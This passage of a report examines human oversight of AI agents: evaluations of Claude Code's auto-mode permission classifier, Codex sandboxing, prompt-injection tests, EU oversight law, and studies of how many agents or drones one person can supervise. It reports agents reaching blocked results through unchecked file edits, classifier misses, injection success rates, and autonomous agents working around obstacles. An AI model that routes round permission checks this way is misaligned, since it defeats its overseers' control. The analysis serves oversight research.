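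Ji, Li and colleagues reported the outside test in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (April 2026). They wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems, such as cleaning up old files. Each request made the goal clear but left some doubt about which items the agent should touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 actions it should have stopped, according to *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, BestHub's summary of the paper.

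Much of the gap came from actions the classifier never received. When the expected command wasn't available, the agent often got the same result by editing a file in the project folder, which auto mode permits without a check. The counts imply that 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were such edits, so even a perfect classifier would have missed 36 percent.

The classifier also blocked 31.9 percent of the safe actions it judged, so it was not simply too lenient. Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's figures to the choice of cases. Anthropic's review of the classifier's misses supports this explanation. In most of them, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. This error is most likely when a request has unclear limits, and people who work on shared systems routinely make such requests.

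These figures describe an older version. Separate classifier requests now go to Claude Sonnet 5 by default, and Anthropic has added checks, such as whether code is being sent to a public destination. After the evaluation company Apollo Research attacked the classifier with artificial cases, Anthropic strengthened it, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic also found that auto mode caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 paid testers did.

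Its evidence from ordinary use is weaker. Among sessions that a safety system flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

A more recent outside test suggests a limit that a better model would not entirely remove. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran auto mode in October with a cheap OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent. Of 682 programming tasks, 14.8 percent ended in harm, compared with 19.7 percent for the same agent with no approval. The share completed safely was also lower with auto mode, at 44.0 percent compared with 57.4 percent without approval. The software around the agent differed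 between the two runs, so the classifier may not explain all of the difference in results.

The classifier reads commands, but a command's text doesn't always show what it will do. An ordinary command to clear temporary files and rebuild a program can delete the source code if the project's cleanup script is written to do that. Under auto mode, harm occurred in 62.7 percent of the tasks where it was hidden in tools like this script.

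Wu and colleagues' alternative runs each command in an isolated copy, records what changes, and lets a model decide whether to keep the result. Used inside Claude Code in place of the built-in classifier, it cut harm to 10.0 percent on the programming tasks and 6.9 percent on the hidden ones. This works because the copy can be restored to its earlier state. A company's customer database is usually on another server, so a trial merge would change the actual data. The company would need a test copy of the database, which would not include changes colleagues made after it was created.

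### OpenAI's Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, also has an automatic reviewer, but relies more on restricting what the agent can reach. By default, it runs in a sandbox, an isolated area with no network access, where it can work freely inside the project. The reviewer checks only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Wu and colleagues left Codex out of their comparison because most of the harm in their tasks happens inside the project and would never reach the reviewer. Claude Code also has a sandbox, which is optional and works alongside its permission modes.

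Anthropic paid Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in 72 situations where a web page or other source contained hidden hostile instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 5.83 percent of attempts succeeded with the automatic reviewer and 19.03 percent with full access.

The test is limited evidence about permission modes, because most of the difference probably came from the models. Claude models in bypass mode, with no classifier, still had an average attack rate of only 0.09 percent. A competitor also commissioned the test, which used versions from July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer. The fall from 19.03 to 5.83 percent within Codex is better evidence that automatic review helps.

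### Human oversight in law and in company rules

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when something is wrong, interpret the output correctly, and stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. She must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely.

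Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. An agent that merges duplicate customer records probably isn't, while one that assesses individuals' creditworthiness generally would be. The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit and hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Companies should check the current text for the date that applies to them.

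Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, but it does not prescribe a level of automation. A designer could therefore comply through human approval in one case and close monitoring in another. Feng and colleagues' level 5 is hard to reconcile with the article because an observer with only a log and an off-switch would struggle to reverse a particular decision.

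Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct sets rules for the behaviour of the model itself. The draft, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, would require models to accept being shut down and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. At the time, Microsoft had not used the draft in training, but it planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. A model trained this way would treat a refused permission as a reason to stop, whereas Feng and colleagues' fully autonomous agent keeps changing its approach until it gets past an obstacle.

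## How many robots or agents one person can supervise

Every permission that lets an agent carry on without asking also gives its user time to start another agent. How many she can supervise depends on how long each one can work alone and how much of her time it takes when she comes back to it. Robotics researchers have studied both quantities since the early 2000s. Neglect time is how long a robot can work unattended, on average, before its performance falls below an acceptable standard. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back up to that standard. Together they give the fan-out, the number of robots one person can supervise effectively:

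fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If a robot works well for nine minutes alone and then needs one minute of attention, the fan-out is 9 ÷ 1 + 1, or 10. While the operator spends a minute on one robot, the other nine keep working, and she gets back to each just as its nine minutes run out. The added 1 counts the robot she is attending to.

This result holds only if the robots are alike and independent of each other and the operator is never late. With ten robots, she would also be busy every minute of the hour. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several studies in which performance fell considerably once people were busy more than 70 percent of the time. Within that limit, she could supervise seven robots.

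### Robots that have to wait

Robots don't need help at evenly spaced moments. If two need it at once, the operator deals with one while the other waits. A robot also waits when the operator has lost track of it and doesn't know that it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

With two minutes of waiting, the estimate becomes 9 ÷ (1 + 2) + 1, or 4. It has fallen by more than half, although the robots are no less capable than before.

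This is a cautious way of counting, because a robot in a queue doesn't take up the operator's time. With four robots on a 12-minute cycle, she would be busy for only four minutes in every 12. Waiting time also increases as the team grows and queues get longer, so a designer who measures it with four robots can't assume it would be the same with eight. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as an upper limit, not a prediction.

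In a test of the idea, 12 people, nine of them military officers or cadets, each supervised four simulated drones attacking air defences. The test compared four kinds of computer help: a table of times, a visual timeline, a timeline with advice on how to spread out busy periods, and management by exception, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

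Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they were in a queue and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed their problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 percent in the busier ones. Including the waiting lowered the estimated capacity by 36 percent with management by exception, the version that automated the most work, and by as much as 67 percent in the other versions.

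The timeline with advice did badly in busy sessions because people became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed their attention. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. Still, the difference between the two kinds of waiting is large enough to suggest that designers should make problems easier to see before trying to make operators faster.

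### How many vehicles people have managed

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) compares studies in which one person supervised several vehicles. It divides the work into keeping a vehicle stable, navigating, and managing the mission, which includes choosing targets and using sensors. In every study, automation kept the vehicles stable. The table shows the most vehicles that one person managed effectively, with the nearest levels of automation on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

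| Navigation | Mission decisions | Most vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone (1) | Person alone (1) | 1 |
| Computer suggests or needs approval (4–5) | Person alone (1) | 2 |
| Person alone (1) | Computer suggests or needs approval (4–5) | 2 |
| Approval or veto (4–6) | Approval (4–5) | 4 |
| Approval (4–5) | Approval (4–5) | 4 |
| Approval (4–5) | A few options, or approval (3–5) | 5 |
| Automatic (7–10) | Approval or veto (4–6) | 8 |
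| Veto (6) | None (air traffic control) | 11 |
| Automatic (7–10) | Approval (4–5) | 12 |

People managed four or five vehicles when they had to approve both routes and mission decisions. The review associates the increase to 8–12 vehicles with management by exception in navigation or in the mission, though its own table mainly supports the link with navigation. The person supervising 12 cruise missiles still approved mission decisions but had no role in routing. Operators may therefore be able to keep the decisions that matter most to them if they can give up the routine ones.

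Designers can't treat these figures as ready-made limits. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues assigned the levels of automation afterwards, to studies done for other purposes, and most of those studies relied on an expert's opinion that performance was acceptable. The missiles also flew fast and did not return, so their operators had little to do. A related study that accounted for missed targets and delays predicted the best results with two to four drones and a marked decline beyond about five.

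The number also depends on what supervision involves. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016), Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues found that experienced military operators could monitor the condition of up to 15 drones but manage the missions and cameras of only three. Before the researchers improved the displays, operators took five minutes per drone to compare 13 readings with a paper checklist, so a fault in a group of five could go unseen for 25 minutes.

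*GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising automated engineering and operations, cites field trials in which one person supervised 100 robots of different kinds, but the supervisor's workload repeatedly exceeded the threshold for overload. American rules for small civil drones, however, allow one person to fly only one at a time without a waiver.

### Models built from observed operators

Fan-out is a single number calculated from averages, so a designer can't use it to predict how well a team of four robots would do or whether a new feature would help. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme tried to answer such questions with a simulation built from records of people operating robots. The records covered how a robot's situation changed while the operator dealt with it and while she left it alone, how long she took to move on, and which robot she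 chose next. The model distinguished 22 situations, such as carrying an object along a known path or standing idle outside.

In one experiment, 64 people sent teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to collect objects from a building that would blow up after eight minutes. They gained a point for each object and lost one for each robot still inside at the end. Larger teams collected more objects, but teams of eight did not reliably collect more than teams of six. Losses rose as teams grew from two robots to four and from four to six. The best team size therefore depends on how much it matters to lose a robot, which the fan-out formula doesn't include.

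Crandall and colleagues then used records of people working unaided to predict the effects of two aids. One suggested where to look on a map and saved about five seconds per search. The predictions for this aid were within the margin of error at every team size. The other aid let idle robots choose their own destinations unless the operator objected within 15 seconds. They predicted that small teams would lose fewer robots with it, but those teams lost slightly more, though the increase was too small to be reliable. Overtrust may explain this. The model could not have predicted overtrust because it assumed that people would behave as before when the robots became more independent.

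Goodrich and colleagues saw operators change their behaviour in other ways. Besides the experiment with the Tetris interruptions, they ran three more, with 80 people in all. In one, 16 people guided a robot through a maze while doing arithmetic. When the robot could follow a path by itself, they took longer to notice that it was stuck, which is the unnoticed waiting that Cummings and Mitchell measured. An alarm and a flashing icon removed the difference.

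In another experiment, 23 people supervised three robots in mazes. They did better than a model had predicted in the hardest mazes, when they had to steer at least two of the robots themselves. They spread the robots around the maze, sent whichever was closest to a goal, and ignored distant goals, whereas the model assumed that they would attend to one robot after another and guide each to its own goal. People can therefore exceed a predicted capacity by changing what they ask the robots to do.

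Goodrich and colleagues call this way of directing a group "playbook-style management," and it may also require different information. In their last experiment, 30 people planned a mission in which three robots had to reach their targets at coordinated times. Planning with a map of the possible paths took more effort and led to riskier plans than planning with displays of arrival times and costs.

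### Running several AI agents

Work with AI agents also involves neglect time and interaction time, though people divide their time differently. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers use coding agents and asked them to draw how they worked. The developers treated reviewing finished work as a separate stage, whereas Sheridan's account of supervisory control included checking results in monitoring. They also distinguished monitoring an agent from waiting for it, and while waiting they planned another task or watched YouTube. Waiting corresponds roughly to neglect time, while planning, correcting and reviewing make up the interaction time.

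Few studies have directly measured parallel work so far. In an experiment by Long and colleagues, 16 developers had 20 minutes to complete six small programming tasks with agents. They did this once with ordinary tools and once with added software that planned the work, kept a record of it and had a dashboard showing which agents needed attention. With the added software, the average peak number of agents rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of completed tasks rose from 4.19 to 5.69. Most participants were fairly new to running agents in parallel, and 11 had said beforehand that they missed changes in an agent's status. The dashboard probably helped in much the same way as Goodrich's alarm.

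However, the developers did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. They also didn't have to review or merge the code, so 3.25 is the number of agents they could keep running. The number whose work they could have checked may be lower.

Neglect time seems to have grown much faster than the number of agents one person supervises. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default. If an agent used to stop every five minutes for an answer that took one minute, increasing the interval to 45 minutes would raise its fan-out from 6 to 46. Yet an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, who uses auto mode for all his coding, told Vorwerck that he usually has three or four sessions open.

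He is only one person, but there are good reasons to expect such a gap. Neglect time ends when the work falls below standard, which can happen before the agent next interrupts its supervisor. An agent that misunderstands its task in the third minute may continue for another 42 minutes without stopping. Even when the agent has understood the task, somebody has to check its work.

### When checking takes longer than giving instructions

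The same engineer once started an agent at ten in the evening and found three sets of code changes waiting after it stopped at five in the morning. Starting such a job may take a few minutes, but reading the results can take much longer. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 69 percent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code. Fifty-nine percent found it very or extremely demanding to understand and review code they hadn't written, and 58 percent said the same about tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Most still said that agents reduced their workload. The sample wasn't representative, but the respondents had regular experience of the work.

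Part of the problem is that agents write faster than people read. At the rates Long and colleagues cite, a person who is concentrating needs between three and a half and ten minutes to read the code an agent writes in one minute. The ratio for a whole job is lower because agents also spend time searching and running tests.

The fan-out formula can account for the time spent checking an agent's work if interaction time covers both instructions and review. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes on a job that takes two minutes to explain. Without checking, the fan-out would be 30 ÷ 2 + 1, or 16. If checking the result takes 13 minutes, interaction time rises to 15 minutes and the fan-out falls to 30 ÷ 15 + 1, or 3. The table compares some ways to improve on this, ignoring waiting time.

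| Change | Fan-out | Jobs checked per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Halve the time for instructions | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| Halve the time for checking | 4.5 | 7.1 |
| Make the agent twice as fast | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Give it jobs nine times as large, which take nine times as long to do and check | 3.3 | 4.5 (in jobs of the original size) |

A faster agent doesn't increase the amount of checked work, because the person is already busy all the time, at 15 minutes per job. She just needs fewer agents to fill her hour. Longer runs also help little if the checking grows with the work. If each minute of an agent's work takes r minutes to check, the fan-out can't exceed 1 + 1/r, however long the agent can run alone. In this example, r is 13/30, so the limit is about 3.3.

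She can still start more agents than that. If six agents took their jobs from a list prepared in advance, they would finish 12 an hour, while she could check fewer than five. After eight hours, about 59 jobs would be waiting for her to check. She would be tempted to check each one less carefully, which would raise the calculated fan-out only by lowering the standard of her checks.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum review load for each reviewer, based on the risk of the work. When a reviewer's load exceeds that maximum, the system should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers. This is sensible, but it requires finding the right maximum. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats it as an open question how many agents an expert can oversee reliably without too much fatigue or too many errors.

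Adding supervisors doesn't always help. Porat and colleagues found that teams of drone operators generally did better than one person with the same number of drones. But one person had the advantage when the tasks were similar or the areas overlapped, because a team then had to coordinate.

Agents' work in a shared database overlaps considerably. Suppose the employee spends five minutes instructing the agent that merges customer records, and it takes half an hour to propose 900 merges. If she checks every pair, which takes five hours, her fan-out (the number of such agents she can supervise at once) is only 1.1. If she checks only the 100 unclear pairs, it rises to about 1.8, still too low for a second agent of the same kind, let alone the three she has running.

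The formula also requires the agents to be independent, and her three are not. If one corrects an address that another used to match two customers, she has to compare their changes as well as check each agent's work. Three agents make three pairs to compare, and six make 15. Most of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed avoided this by giving agents separate files or tasks. One developer who let the work overlap found that reconciling the differences took longer than doing the jobs in sequence.

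A robot loses time while it waits in a queue. A list of proposed merges can also become wrong while it waits, because colleagues keep editing the records. If the employee leaves the list until the next morning, she may have to check again whether the pairs still match.

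## Time pressure: approving in advance or vetoing in time

Under management by consent, an agent merges two customer records only after an employee approves. Under management by exception, it merges them when the veto window closes unless she has vetoed the merge, so it may act before she has looked. Real veto windows fall between two extremes. A window that never closes makes the two arrangements the same, because the agent can never treat her silence as permission, and a window with no length gives her no chance to stop the merge.

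Requiring consent means nothing happens until somebody agrees, which makes it look safer than a veto. It protects the records only if that person notices what is wrong with a proposal, and people notice less when they are in a hurry.

### Pilots who approved faulty plans

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, tested this with 30 Boeing 757 pilots. Each pilot flew eight descents while responding to a series of clearances, the instructions that air traffic controllers give to aircraft. Every descent contained a conflict: either the clearance itself set incompatible goals, or the clearance was sound but the aircraft's automated systems were about to carry it out incorrectly. The pilots could disallow the systems' proposed actions or intervene.

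The pilots often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure, and so let the automation go ahead. They were particularly bad at catching faults in how it would carry out the clearance, and missed these most often when it did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute these failures to the system's poor feedback and the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do.

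Olson (2000), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes automation doing more than a pilot expects. When a pilot enters a new landing runway in a 757's flight computer, the computer also deletes the altitude limits the pilot had entered for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, because it needs a new descent path. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, air traffic control still expects the aircraft to keep to the limits. A pilot who checks that the computer has accepted the new runway sees the change he expected and may not look for others.

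Olson thinks this kind of checking is common in highly automated cockpits. Pilots look at particular readings to confirm that the system is doing what they asked, instead of scanning all the instruments. They can catch the system failing to make a change they requested, but probably not making one they didn't request.

People who approve an AI agent's commands could easily make the same mistake. Suppose the employee asks the agent to put all telephone numbers in the customer table in the same format. The agent proposes a command that does this but also blanks every number it can't interpret. If the request for approval describes only the formatting, she has no reason to refuse, however long she looks at it. A list of everything the command would change, with the changes she didn't ask for at the top, would give her a much better chance of noticing the blanked numbers.

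The layout of such a list matters too. Olson cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the right page of the flight computer still missed the error shown there. The page was full of numbers that looked alike.

Time pressure makes all this worse. According to a review that Olson summarises, people in a hurry use less information or examine it more superficially, give more weight to the sources that seem most important, and tend to stick with one strategy. Someone reviewing in a hurry is therefore likely to overlook a side effect that nobody asked for.

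Olson's example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The crew had accepted an unexpected offer to fly straight in to the airport, which left them short of time. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered only the letter R, which the flight computer matched to a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise that they were heading the wrong way, and the aircraft hit the ground. They had fully consented to the route by entering the command themselves, but they had not understood where it led.

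### What pilots prefer

Airline pilots nonetheless strongly preferred management by consent to both management by exception and full automation when Olson and Sarter surveyed 206 of them for *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*. They most often gave control as the reason. Their preference shifted towards management by exception when time pressure or workload was high, or when the task was less critical.

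The shift for less critical tasks is easy to defend because a mistake does little harm, but the shift under time pressure is more worrying. The experiment suggests that hurried pilots check the machine's proposals poorly, and under management by exception the machine carries out even proposals they have not checked at all. Pilots may simply have preferred to object late rather than accept a delay they had no time for. But 78 percent of them also said that automation had surprised them at some point, and a substantial number had found it too easy to override, too difficult, or both at different times.

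A small calculation shows how much depends on the proposals that a person never reaches. Suppose an agent proposes 100 merges, of which 10 are wrong. Let r be the share of proposals the employee reads in time, and d the share of errors she spots among those she reads. If the errors are spread evenly and she never rejects a good merge, the number of bad merges that go ahead is:

- under consent, 10 × r × (1 − d)
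- under exception, 10 × (1 − r × d)

A reviewer with plenty of time might read everything and spot 80 percent of the errors, but in a hurry she might read half and spot 40 percent.

| Arrangement | Plenty of time | In a hurry |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | 2 bad merges | 3 bad merges, and 50 proposals still waiting |
| Exception | 2 bad merges | 8 bad merges |
| Consent, but she approves unread proposals to clear the list | 2 bad merges | 8 bad merges |

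The first two formulas differ by 10 × (1 − r), the number of errors she never reads. This difference doesn't depend on how good she is at spotting errors. A veto protects the records as well as approval does if she can read every proposal before the window closes. Otherwise, approval protects them better but creates a queue.

The last row shows how she can lose that protection. Fifty waiting proposals are a nuisance, and the quickest way to get rid of them is to approve them all. She would then have management by exception in practice, though the log would record her approval of every merge. (People also approve things out of habit when nobody is hurrying them.)

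### Too early or too late

The calculation assumes that the employee can recognise a problem if she looks at it. But the evidence is often incomplete, and she has to choose between acting on what she knows and waiting to learn more. Dekker and Woods studied this choice in air traffic control (*To Intervene or not to Intervene*, 1999).

Management by exception has been traced back to office managers in the late nineteenth century. In 1911 Frederick Taylor, a founder of scientific management, recommended that managers receive only summaries, after an assistant had gone through them and pointed out anything unusually good or bad. Engineers applied the idea to machines in the mid-1970s, with a computer as the assistant. By the 1990s, planners wanted to apply it to air traffic. Aircraft would choose their own routes and keep clear of each other, and controllers would step in only when something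 went wrong. There would be no countdown before each manoeuvre, so controllers would have to decide for themselves when to object.

Dekker and Woods distinguish an exception from an anomaly, which is any departure from what should be happening. An aircraft with a broken radio is an anomaly. It becomes an exception only if the other pilots aren't dealing with it properly, or soon won't be. A computer can detect a broken radio fairly easily, but it has a much harder time judging how well other people will cope with it.

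Since the new system did not yet exist, Dekker and Woods invented incidents that could happen in it. They gave four experienced controllers, an airline dispatcher and a pilot the proposed rules, showed them a picture of a future radar screen, and asked them to solve each problem together. In one incident, two streams of traffic were crossing when an aircraft's radio failed. Its pilot had just reported starting to climb, and its altitude reporting had failed too. Nobody knew how high it was, or whether it would continue to its home base or land somewhere nearer.

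One controller wanted to take charge of all the incoming aircraft and keep them five miles apart. The others objected that this would cause a scramble and might waste half the airspace. Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would swamp the controller with messages. Taking charge of only the leading aircraft would mix controlled and uncontrolled traffic, which could make things worse. They considered a general warning, but had little to warn about because they didn't know what the silent aircraft would do. In the end they asked whether they had to do anything, and one suggested that the pilots could probably see the aircraft better on their own collision displays.

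Dekker and Woods conclude that the timing of an intervention limits the form it can take. An air traffic controller who steps in early doesn't yet know which aircraft are at risk, so she has to restrict many of them, which is hard to justify. If she waits until she knows, only a few aircraft may need help, but she has to take over when the situation has already deteriorated and little time is left to fix it. Dekker and Woods call this a double bind and argue that training and experience cannot remove it.

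Six people discussing still pictures can't establish anything so general. The participants had no practice with the rules, and a controller who had worked under them for a year might recognise a dangerous case sooner. But these experienced controllers could not agree on what to do even without a strict time limit, and a deadline would hardly have helped.

Experience may also not teach controllers the right moment to step in. After a narrow escape, they may start intervening earlier, but then they can't find out what would have happened if they had waited. They may then drift back towards waiting longer, until they have another narrow escape. The employee would have the same trouble if she stopped an agent whenever its work looked odd, since she would rarely learn whether it was about to correct itself.

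Dekker and Woods argue that an alarm telling the supervisor when to step in doesn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to decide when it should go off. An early alarm often means nothing, while a late one leaves the supervisor to take over in the middle of the trouble. They would prefer the machine to report continuously how much difficulty it is having, so that she can ask questions before she has to take over. They also found that in one incident the controllers had the easier option of telling all aircraft where not to go instead of directing each one. The employee might similarly put every customer with an unpaid invoice off limits while she investigates, which would prevent the riskiest merges and let the agent keep working.

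### Thirty seconds to stop a drone

Unlike the controllers, some participants in the drone experiment that Cummings and Mitchell used to estimate fan-out had a countdown. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe what happened to their decisions in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Each of the 12 participants had two half-hour sessions. The plan changed seven times in the quieter session and 13 times in the busier one, sometimes two or three times within a minute.

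Under management by exception, a box appeared on the screen up to 30 seconds before a drone armed its weapon, and another appeared before it fired. Each box named the target and counted down the seconds, and the participant could veto either step. Under the other three arrangements, the participant gave the commands to arm and fire.

Some of the changes cancelled a target, so a drone attack on it would be a serious mistake. Drones attacked a cancelled target once in the quieter sessions and seven times in the busier ones. Each participant normally had two chances to make the mistake in the quieter session and three in the busier one, so the rate rose from roughly 4 percent to 19 percent. The effect of the faster pace was statistically significant.

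The effect of the veto is much less clear. In the busier sessions, more of these mistakes occurred under management by exception and fully manual planning than under the two arrangements in between. But the groups were small, and the differences were not statistically significant. Mitchell and colleagues still list the extra mistakes in their summary as a drawback of management by exception, although their test does not support that conclusion.

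In other respects, management by exception did well. It had the best overall scores, although in the busier sessions it reliably beat only the timeline with scheduling advice. Its users also had the best grasp of what the drones were doing at the moment, though Mitchell and colleagues had expected them to become bored or complacent. But these users were as slow to answer a simulated commander's questions as the people who had to do everything themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that keeping track of drones acting on their own took effort.

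The design of the veto box may have contributed to the mistakes. It showed which target the drone was about to attack, but operators learned that a target was off the list from a separate message window, perhaps several minutes earlier. Someone managing three other drones may need more than thirty seconds to remember why she should veto an attack, even though clicking the button takes only a moment. A better box would show any recent change to the target's status next to the countdown. In the customer database, the announcement of a merge could show whether a colleague had edited either record in the past hour.

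An earlier experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002), also with several simulated aircraft, appears to contradict these results. Mitchell and colleagues report that people in it performed better under management by consent than under manual control or management by exception. Mitchell and colleagues were surprised that the closest equivalent to management by consent in their own experiment, the timeline with advice, did worst.

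The equivalence is doubtful, though. The timeline with advice was at level 4, and its users did badly because rearranging the schedule distracted them. The experiment did not include level 5, so it provides little evidence about consent. Ruff and colleagues' result is more relevant to a designer choosing between approval and veto, and it favours approval.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Mitchell and colleagues had in mind the Patriot air defence missiles, which the US Army often ran in highly automated modes that the researchers place at level 6. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people.

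Air defence is one of the strongest cases for a veto window, because an incoming missile may arrive before anyone has approved a response. But a crew can veto a mistaken launch only if they realise in time that the target is friendly. If their information comes mostly from the system that has just classified the target as hostile, they have little reason to disagree and little time to look for one, so they can't use the veto to stop the most serious mistakes.

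Mitchell and colleagues do not say which mode the Patriots were in on either occasion or how long the crews had to react. The shootdowns are therefore a reason to be cautious about the arrangement, but not proof that a longer window would have saved the aircraft.

They use the Patriot to illustrate errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong action, as opposed to errors of omission, in which someone fails to act. Under management by exception, the same accident can involve both. The machine wrongly fires at a friendly aircraft, and the person supervising it fails to stop it in time. Olson observes a similar shift toward omission among pilots, who made fewer wrong control movements as automated systems took over direct control of aircraft, but more often failed to step in when they should have. Investigators who look only for wrong commands could easily miss these omissions.

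### From approving to interrupting

Users of AI agents seem to move away from consent as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared Claude Code users by how many sessions they had completed. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. The rate rose from 5 percent of turns, among people with around ten sessions, to about 9 percent. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

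Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action before it happens, so they have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this evidence, it advises policymakers to ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene, instead of requiring approval for every action.

Olson and Sarter's experiment gives some support to this advice, since requiring the pilots' consent often failed to stop a faulty plan. But the results also count against relying on interruption, because someone who can't find a fault while the machine waits is unlikely to find it while the machine is already working. Interrupting also gives the user less protection than a veto window, because the agent doesn't announce each action and pause. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so in half of all turns the user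 had less time than that to notice a problem and stop the agent before it finished.

The interruption rate is also weak evidence that users are catching mistakes. In 32 percent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the user supplied missing technical information or corrected the agent. Another 17 percent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Others happened because the user had enough help to continue alone, wanted to take the next step herself, or had changed her mind about the task. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they add information or corrections in only about 3 percent of turns. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmful actions users stopped or missed.

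Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more guidance. Users who disliked working with it may have left before reaching 750 sessions. Manual approval was also the default at the time, so some of the increase in automatic approval may be people finding the setting they already wanted. Since August 2026, most new users have started in auto mode, so they may never approve each action, as earlier users did, and learn from it what the agent tends to get wrong.

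Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise. A programmer can run the tests and compare versions before releasing anything, so she can often find an error after the agent has finished. This makes it sensible to let the agent work and interrupt it occasionally. That approach is much less suitable for a payment or an email to a customer, because the only useful check is before it is sent.

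Fortunately, such actions seem to be rare. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and judged only 0.8 percent irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 250 actions in a job would need to ask for approval about twice. Few people would find that a burden, even in a hurry, and they would be more likely to consider two requests properly than 250. The figure is rough, because Claude judged each action on its own, and an action that looks reversible may not be once other people have relied on it. But it suggests that users don't have to choose one arrangement for every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems, even with auto mode on.

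### Who decides what counts as an exception

An automatic reviewer such as the one in auto mode decides which of the agent's actions need a person's attention, as Taylor's assistant does. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its reviewer blocks about 4 percent of the actions it examines. The agent can often continue another way, so the user is interrupted in only about 7 percent of conversations that use this reviewer.

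A low figure helps the user concentrate, but it could mean either that the reviewer's threshold is well chosen or that the reviewer lets too much through. The reviewer is an alarm with a set threshold, so Dekker and Woods's objection applies to it. When it alerts the user, she has to decide about work she hasn't been following, possibly while the agent and several others wait.

Agents can partly avoid this by asking for help before they reach the threshold. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and that it did so more often than people interrupted it. This is close to what Dekker and Woods wanted, a machine that tells its supervisor when the work is getting difficult. But the agent has to recognise that it is having difficulty, and one that has confidently mistaken a father and son for one customer won't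 ask about them. Anthropic also warns that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

When the agent asks the user something, the way it asks can affect the answer. Claude Code stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 percent of cases). In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with the agent. At points where more than one option was reasonable, the experimenters randomly assigned which one the agent favoured, and the analysts chose that option 86 percent of the time. Following the agent was not necessarily a mistake, but the analysts' consent added less independent judgement than it seemed to.

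Neither the trial nor the studies of Claude Code and Cursor tested the effect of time pressure, so the best evidence on hurried approval still comes from pilots. A simple experiment with agents could show users the same faulty commands with ten seconds, one minute or no limit to respond. For half of the users, the commands would run if they did not answer. Some of the commands should do more than the user asked, because pilots were most likely to approve faults of that kind.

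## Override latency: how long it takes to stop an action

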